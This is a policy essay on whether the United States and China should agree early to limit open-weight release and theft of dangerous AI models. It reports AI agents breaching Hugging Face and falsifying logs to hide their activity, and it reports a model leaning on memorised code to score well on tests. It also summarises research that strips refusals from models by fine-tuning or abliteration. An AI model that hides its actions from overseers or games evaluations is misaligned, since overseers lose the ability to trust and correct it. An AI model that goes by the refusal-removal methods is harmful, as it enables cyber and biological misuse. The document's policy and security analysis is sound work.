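# Limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities through early agreement between great powers

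## Models, weights and the argument for early agreement

Some AI models can help a person break into computer systems, and some may be able to help make a biological weapon. One proposal in AI governance is for the United States and China to agree early to limit who may hold such models. Its supporters fear that a later agreement would have little left to control, because even a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make is a computer file that can be copied.

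### What a copy gives its holder

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The developer's computers find the weights during training by adjusting them over billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the first and most expensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages fit the model to particular uses and train it to refuse some requests.

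Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Frontier models (the most capable at a given date) are probably much larger, but they are still files. Anyone who holds a copy does need computers to run it, which is a real limit. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, so they use more computing power per question than older ones did. A person with a few suitable chips can run a model of moderate size, but running thousands of copies of a large one takes a data centre, or a rented share of one. The holder doesn't need the chip fleet, the data or the engineers that produced the weights.

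AI developers differ in how much access they give outsiders to their models. Google gave outside users no access to Flamingo. Midjourney offers its image model only through its own interface, while Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to Claude 4. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples, but it keeps the weights. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have made the weights of Llama 4 and R1 available for download. The important difference for control is between keeping the weights and releasing them, because a downloaded model can run on machines unknown to its developer.

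The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access through a service. The developer can log requests, block dangerous answers and close accounts. When someone finds a flaw, the developer can fix the model for everyone at once. People who craft requests to get round the safeguards still succeed at a high rate, but the developer has a chance to notice and respond.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The developer cannot see what users ask or cut off their access. It can publish a repaired version, but it cannot make anyone adopt it. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down, which puts off casual users, but determined users will look for a copy elsewhere. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. People often call these models "open source", usually inaccurately, since most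 developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to Llama, though such terms do little to stop someone planning a crime.

Open release also does a lot of good, which is why some people oppose restricting it. Groups that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt an open one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face on the side of open ones, although OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss.

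### Dangerous capabilities and their spread

A dangerous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, or that would let a model escape human control. A model's help is material if it gets a novice past the point where he would otherwise have failed, but not if it only repeats what is in a textbook.

The evidence on cyberattack includes real incidents from 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts, from Reuters, how nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These cases bear on loss of control as much as on cyberattack. Because OpenAI keeps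 its strongest models closed, they are evidence that the capability exists, but not that outsiders have obtained it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, refers to government intelligence teams that have documented hostile states automating cyberattacks with frontier models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, though his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) include no example. For biological weapons, the evidence comes from tests. Several developers have reported that their evaluations no longer rule out a high level of risk, but OpenAI reported that gpt-oss stayed below its "high" thresholds even in versions fine-tuned for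 harm.

A dangerous capability spreads when more actors acquire it. This can happen when a developer publishes a model's weights, a thief steals them, a competitor trains its own model to imitate the original's answers (distillation), or someone else independently builds an equally capable model. Much of the worry concerns non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations, which are harder to deter than a state with territory to lose.

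### Control regimes and the two powers

A control regime is a set of international rules, with checks and penalties, on who may build, hold or run models above a stated level of danger. States have built regimes of very uneven strength for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but none for AI. Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, but these have no enforcement or verification, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) does not class them as arms control.

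The great powers here are the United States and China because their companies make the strongest models. Bessent has called them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". American developers make most of the leading closed models, while Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have become especially important suppliers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agreement would therefore miss many of the best open-weight models if China stayed out, and most of the best models overall if the United States did.

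Two rivals are unlikely to agree to contain a danger that only one of them recognises, so it matters that their lists of extreme risks overlap. GCSP finds four that recur in American, Chinese and other policy documents: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems that their operators cannot predict or control. Mass persuasion is a minor part of the argument about weights. The GCSP article introduces all four as risks "nobody disputes", which is too strong, because it later describes loss of control as the most debated of them.

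China's fullest statement is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, issued it with contributions from research laboratories and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Its drafters expect open models to make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and they expect defects in widely used base models to carry over into whatever is built on them. They also warn that extremists could use AI systems to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, "undermining existing control regimes" (quoted in China Daily). Their first principle is human control, and they suggest circuit breakers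 for extreme situations. But on open weights, they propose little more than better assessment of how flaws spread.

The American counterparts are more recent and focus more on cyberattacks. In May 2026 Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing. There is also some agreement on where the top tier of models begins. Chinese standards-writers put the threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and the drafters of a bipartisan bill in Congress are aiming for a similar threshold.

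So far, the agreement is only about what to fear. Framework 2.0 is not binding, and it covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which the Communist Party would put first. Sheehan and Singer observe that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. The American scheme is voluntary, and neither the framework nor the executive order requires developers to hold back a dangerous model. Still, the shared language has reached the highest level of government. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

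### The argument in four claims

The case for early agreement joins points that different writers make for different purposes. In its barest form it runs:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them or supervise their use.
2. When a developer keeps the weights, thieves can still steal them, and competitors can still imitate the model's abilities.
3. A control regime fails if enough capable copies lie outside it, and waiting makes that likelier.
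4. Neither the United States nor China can prevent this alone, and each has reason to want to prevent it.

Therefore the two should agree on limits before many others hold the capabilities.

The first two claims describe how copies of a model spread, with or without the developer's consent. The third is the argument for acting early. A regime can require licences for new training runs and inspect data centres, but if thousands of people already have a dangerous model, these measures won't remove it. The fourth is the argument for an agreement between these two states rather than a national law. Each of these claims is disputed.

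Few people dispute the first claim as a matter of fact. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for tiered release, describes open release as creating "permanent and widely distributed access" to advanced capabilities. People disagree more about how much a given release matters. Many analysts consider marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. By that measure, a new model may add little if a similar one is already public, although many small additions can add up to a large one. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act if capabilities grew.

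Sceptics of the second claim can point out that, as of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. They can add that distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so an imitator does not get ahead of the developer it imitates. Supporters reply that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, and that an imitator can be dangerous without being ahead.

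The word "enough" makes the third claim hard to assess, because for some harms a single copy in the wrong hands might be enough, while with other harms defenders might cope with a great many. The *South China Morning Post* article *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, on the Geneva Centre's site, links delay directly to a lower chance of containing the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. This makes agreement seem urgent, but a sceptic can take the same figure as a sign that diplomacy is too slow to help.

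The fourth claim has support in both countries. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyber and biological risks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* names the columnist Thomas Friedman and David Meale, a former deputy chief of the US embassy in Beijing, among those who want AI high on the two governments' agenda. But the governments have given reasons for doubt. Bessent holds that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, which needs no Chinese consent. Limits on publication would also conflict with positions taken by both presidents. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI,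 and Xi has urged countries to seize the opportunities of open-source AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

A reader can also accept all four claims and still reject the conclusion, or at least its timing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two countries begin by regularly exchanging information and research, without trading concessions. Restrictions on release might follow, but only once gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Supporters of early agreement would answer that copies keep multiplying while the two countries build that trust. The worry in the Brookings paper is that without trust they will not reach an agreement at all.

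## What open release makes irreversible

The first claim in the case for early agreement is that nobody can recall a published model or supervise its use. On 27 July 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 online. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and anyone may use, copy, modify and distribute it. People who have the files can keep them even if Moonshot later withdraws the model.

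### From download to attack tool

Copying starts as soon as a model's weights are published. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread round the world "in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy disagrees, arguing that most people would have to download a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He is probably right that a ban would deter ordinary businesses and casual users. But he concedes that American law cannot easily reach facilities and users abroad. A ban also would not delete copies already saved on private drives.

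A person who runs a model privately, on his own machines, leaves no record with its developer. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the language model ran on the attackers' own control server and sent commands to a simple program on the victims' network. Investigators often can't tell afterwards which model the attackers used, as the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 admits in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Counts of misuse therefore probably miss more cases involving open models than closed ones.

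The holder can also remove the model's refusals at little cost. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-weight model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, using one graphics chip and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets but kept its general abilities. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, did the same to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single chip.

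Another method, abliteration, needs hardly any training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that a single pattern of internal activity accompanies refusals in 13 open chat models. Someone can edit the weights so that the model no longer produces this pattern. Anthropic tried abliteration on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model refused less and still did most of its normal tasks.

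MacCarthy objects that users can remove the safeguards from closed models too, and there is good evidence for this. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. But the altered model stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still inspect the examples, monitor the requests and close the account. If users remove the safeguards from a model with open weights, the developer cannot reverse it.

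Attackers hardly need to remove the safeguards from several recent models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in July 2026 that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers could get past the refusals by asking again a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could use prompts to get around the limits on Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, and that some had got the model itself to explain how. The public evidence is more limited for biology. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and that it answered. This shows that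 the refusals were gone, but not that the instructions would have worked.

Attackers then add tools. ARTEX is an open-source program that gives a language model a command shell, a shared record of what it has discovered and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. It works with DeepSeek's models and, according to its documentation, with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* mentions a similar program, HexStrike AI, that connects models to more than 150 security tools. Such programs matter for pre-release testing because they keep expanding what users can do with the same weights. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, since it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

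Finally, people sell what they have built. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because hackers were misusing it, but copies still circulate, along with a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Copies of released model weights would presumably keep circulating too, since weights are also just files. There was already a market for such products. NDTV describes a Chinese start-up of about ten people that charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its hacking software and had at least four hacking groups as customers. The start-up used ChatGPT in one attack, so its business did not depend on open weights.

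### How far open models trail closed ones

The harm that an open release adds depends partly on how long closed models have had the same capabilities. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open one. During this lag, defenders can prepare while the developers of the strongest models can still monitor their users.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. The uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which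 is wider than the average gap, so a lag estimated from a single model is rough.

AISI tested hacking ability directly by giving each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technically trained person with little security experience to ones suited to an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words that a model reads or writes) per attempt. AISI then compared each open model with the earlier closed models that had done about as well. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

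In longer exercises, where the models had to carry an attack through a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. AISI's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on the longer exercises, though AISI treats these as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

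AISI also warned against using its figures to infer how far open models trail in other abilities, such as biology. It added that the figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Other estimates differ substantially. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. The LessWrong article *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot train on. Correcting for this would turn four months into nearly eight. The article also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside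 hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

### A forecast, and what happened

AISI's best-known network exercise, "The Last Ones", offers a way to check the lag. It is a 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists GPT-5.5 as the second. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

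Kimi K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. Its weights were public by the end of that month, less than four months after Mythos Preview's result. With only one success in ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The best closed models completed the exercise in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3 therefore beat the forecast if "equal" means completing the exercise at least once, but it performed well below the leading models available that month.

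K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored about 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious result on the test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. The network exercise is also easier than a real attack, because nobody defends the network, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers put in a route for the attacker to find. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

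GLM-5.3 is a clearer case of an open model catching up. Z.ai thought it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. The weights came out four to five months after Mythos Preview, well inside the forecast window. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own strongest hacking models closed, but other testers also found a large improvement. When the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, the model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight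 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Its predecessor had completed none, usually because it stalled after an early stage, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only to support a finding it had already made. Closed models do this too, so it does not necessarily distort the lag, but scores may overstate how good all of these models are at discovering flaws.

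Estimates of the lag disagree even for this one model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, estimates about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The lag is six to seven months on Epoch's index of hacking ability, as listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On Irregular's scenarios, closed models began making similar progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A range of four to eight months seems fair for hacking, but using it for biology would be a mistake because nobody has published a comparable series there.

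Developers may now widen the lag deliberately. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the offensive abilities of Hy4 before releasing it and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. These decisions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of offensive abilities. They affect only new models, so anyone with a copy of K3 or GLM-5.3 can still use it at the level it reached in the summer.

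### Building the safeguard into the weights

Since a developer can't supervise a published model, the remaining technical hope is to publish one that lacks the dangerous ability and is hard to retrain to have it. Researchers have tried three approaches: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, removing knowledge of it from a finished model (unlearning), and training a model so that fine-tuning fails to restore what the developer removed (tamper resistance).

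Unlearning has worked poorly so far. Its usual methods disrupt the model's internal activity whenever a dangerous subject comes up, which can block access to the knowledge without removing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a model treated with one leading method and recovered most of the hazardous ability by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples.

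Tamper-resistant training goes further by repeatedly fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, then adjusting the weights so that the attack works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to an attack's settings could defeat such defences. Because a developer can't change the model after release, it has to anticipate every attack beforehand, including ones that haven't been invented yet.

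Data filtering has the best results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that an automatic filter had stripped of text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous subjects and did as well as the others on unrelated ones. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times better than earlier defences that developers apply after training.

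An attack of that size takes little computation. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens on a model of this size come to roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one modern data-centre chip can do in less than a day. Collecting some 200 million words of suitable text would be harder, and would stop most individuals but probably not a state. The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, since a model that reasons well can work from documents it has never seen before.

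Filtering should also suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out specialised virology and lose little that customers want. Offensive hacking draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers and defenders, so filtering it out is likely to reduce the model's usefulness more. Tencent and Moonshot apparently think some reduction is possible. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training data is a good compromise between cost and effect, but that no existing method can eliminate the risk. Bengio and colleagues took a similar view in July 2026, calling data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Their statement is not fully independent of *Deep Ignorance*, because Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the statement and an author of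 the paper.

A developer can instead estimate, before release, how dangerous hostile fine-tuning could make a model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that required writing and running code. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" danger level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available.

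OpenAI was right to test the model an attacker could make from the published one. But the company was judging its own product, and its conclusion holds only for the fine-tuning methods and tools available at the time. OpenAI also relied partly on a comparison with other open models, which cannot rule out that small increases in capability from many releases add up to a large one.

### Who can afford to run one

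Few abusers have the hardware to run the largest models, so some people doubt that releasing these models openly matters much, but abusers could rent the hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each is compressed to half a byte, as is common, the weights alone fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a user would need at least ten, and in practice would probably use two standard servers of eight chips each. Buying them would probably cost more than half a million dollars. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use.

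This would deter a lone hobbyist, and it seems to have deterred some professionals. TeamT5's researchers told NDTV that they had recorded no incidents involving K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. They said hackers preferred DeepSeek, which costs little and has weak safeguards. But $35,000 is less than the Chinese start-up's customers paid for its hacking software, so a well-funded group could afford K3.

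Most users don't need machines of their own, because they can pay a hosting company by the token. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt at its network exercises, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But an abuser who rents one of the very largest models to save money gives up the privacy that makes open weights attractive to criminals, since the host can, if it chooses, log requests and close accounts much as a closed developer can.

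Smaller models remove this choice. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights, under a licence that allows almost any use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). At half a byte per weight, it fits on two H200 chips, which cost $6 an hour at the same assumed rent. When Anthropic gave Flash public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, the model chained the two into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to create one-click attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each by showing it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

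In August 2025 Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If this pattern holds for hacking, which nobody has established, the cost of hardware would hold back the poorest abusers for about a year after a frontier model appears, and richer ones for much less time.

### Misuse on record

The best-documented case so far involves Vapor Panda, an espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China. On 17 October 2026 the group began using ARTEX, which it ran mostly on DeepSeek. Over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of these organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a much higher figure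 of about 140 compromised organisations, which it attributes to remarks the company made to the trade publication CyberScoop. That figure includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

AI seems to have contributed speed and breadth more than new skill. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, and the techniques were familiar. The operator gave the agent a directory of keys exported in 2022 to get into a Greek government body, which had apparently never changed them. A hacker at a keyboard types up to 40 commands an hour, but CrowdStrike saw ARTEX exceed 1,500. The company, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, expects such tools to let "small teams" attack many targets at once. The AI may also have been cheap to run. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion.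 If the group used V4-Pro, that would cost about $17, based on AISI's estimate of $1.19 per 100 million tokens at advertised prices.

The case is incomplete evidence that open release is irreversible, because CrowdStrike's published findings don't establish whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or bought access from DeepSeek or another host. If it bought access, the host could have cut it off, and the case is an example of weak supervision. ARTEX also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, and it could have used an American one. TeamT5 has seen another group, Slime22, use Anthropic's closed Claude Code to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company.

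More broadly, TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, mostly DeepSeek and other open models. That is a correlation reported by one firm, and the groups may have grown for other reasons. These groups also work for a state, or seem to, whereas much of the case for early agreement concerns criminals and terrorists, about whom there is less on record. CrowdStrike attributes ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions to a lone individual in China, and Google's investigators have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, but neither company has named the model behind ARTEX. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

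## Theft and imitation of closed models

The second claim in the case for early agreement is that the abilities of closed models spread too. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor users and close accounts, but this does little good once someone else has a model with the same abilities. An employee, or an outsider who breaks in, can steal the weights or the developer's training methods. A competitor can also use the model as a customer and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

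### Stolen weights and stolen methods

An intruder who copies the weights gets the whole model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, describes this as "direct access to the crown jewels of an AI developer's work". Like anyone with an open-weight model, the thief escapes the developer's monitoring and can cheaply remove the trained refusals. The thief also avoids many of the closed model's other safeguards, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers. However, the thief needs hardware to run the model and does not get the developer's later improvements.

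How hard it is to break in depends mostly on the defences. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner finds out only if someone spots an odd login or a large outgoing transfer. No theft had been confirmed up to December 2025, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that no weights were stolen, because a competent intelligence service could have taken them and kept quiet.

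An employee with the right access can take the same file without breaking in. He mainly risks his career and his freedom, though a foreign state could pay or threaten him. In the known leaks, people outside the developer released the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of the French company's early customers leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models in January 2024. Both developers noticed the leaks because the files appeared in public, whereas a spy would not publish them.

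The best-documented insider theft involved methods and designs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a private account in May 2022 and took more than 500. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which kept Google's monitoring from recognising them. Google began to investigate in December 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Outsiders can also gain access to methods. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' discussions of their designs on an internal forum early in 2023, without reaching the systems that held the models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but had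 not made it public.

Stolen methods are useless without chips and data, but the thief can reuse them for every later model. Their value can be roughly estimated from how quickly methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who was a year behind in methods and caught up immediately would therefore reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The study's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months gives a factor of about 1.8 to 5. The real gain would probably be smaller, since competitors publish or rediscover many of the same improvements.

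### RAND's five levels

Nevo and colleagues wrote their report partly because developers and officials had no shared way to describe how secure a laboratory was. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A developer at a given security level (SL) could probably withstand the corresponding class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
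|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with basic skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

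The RAND report lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers can exploit a software flaw, steal a password, tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre, or bribe or threaten staff. At the extreme end, the list includes a military takeover of the site.

A developer that wants to reach SL3 has to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and reduce the number of people who can read the weights. It also has to harden the model's interfaces so that staff and customers can get answers but can't copy the weights. It needs a programme for detecting disloyal employees, regular break-in tests by outside experts, and chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs. A well-run technology company could do most of this with existing products.

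Under SL5, the company would train models and do research on completely isolated networks, with physical limits on how much data could leave. Special hardware would let the model answer questions without exposing its weights, much as banks use sealed devices that apply a secret key but never reveal it. Researchers who now copy models freely between machines would lose time at every step. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

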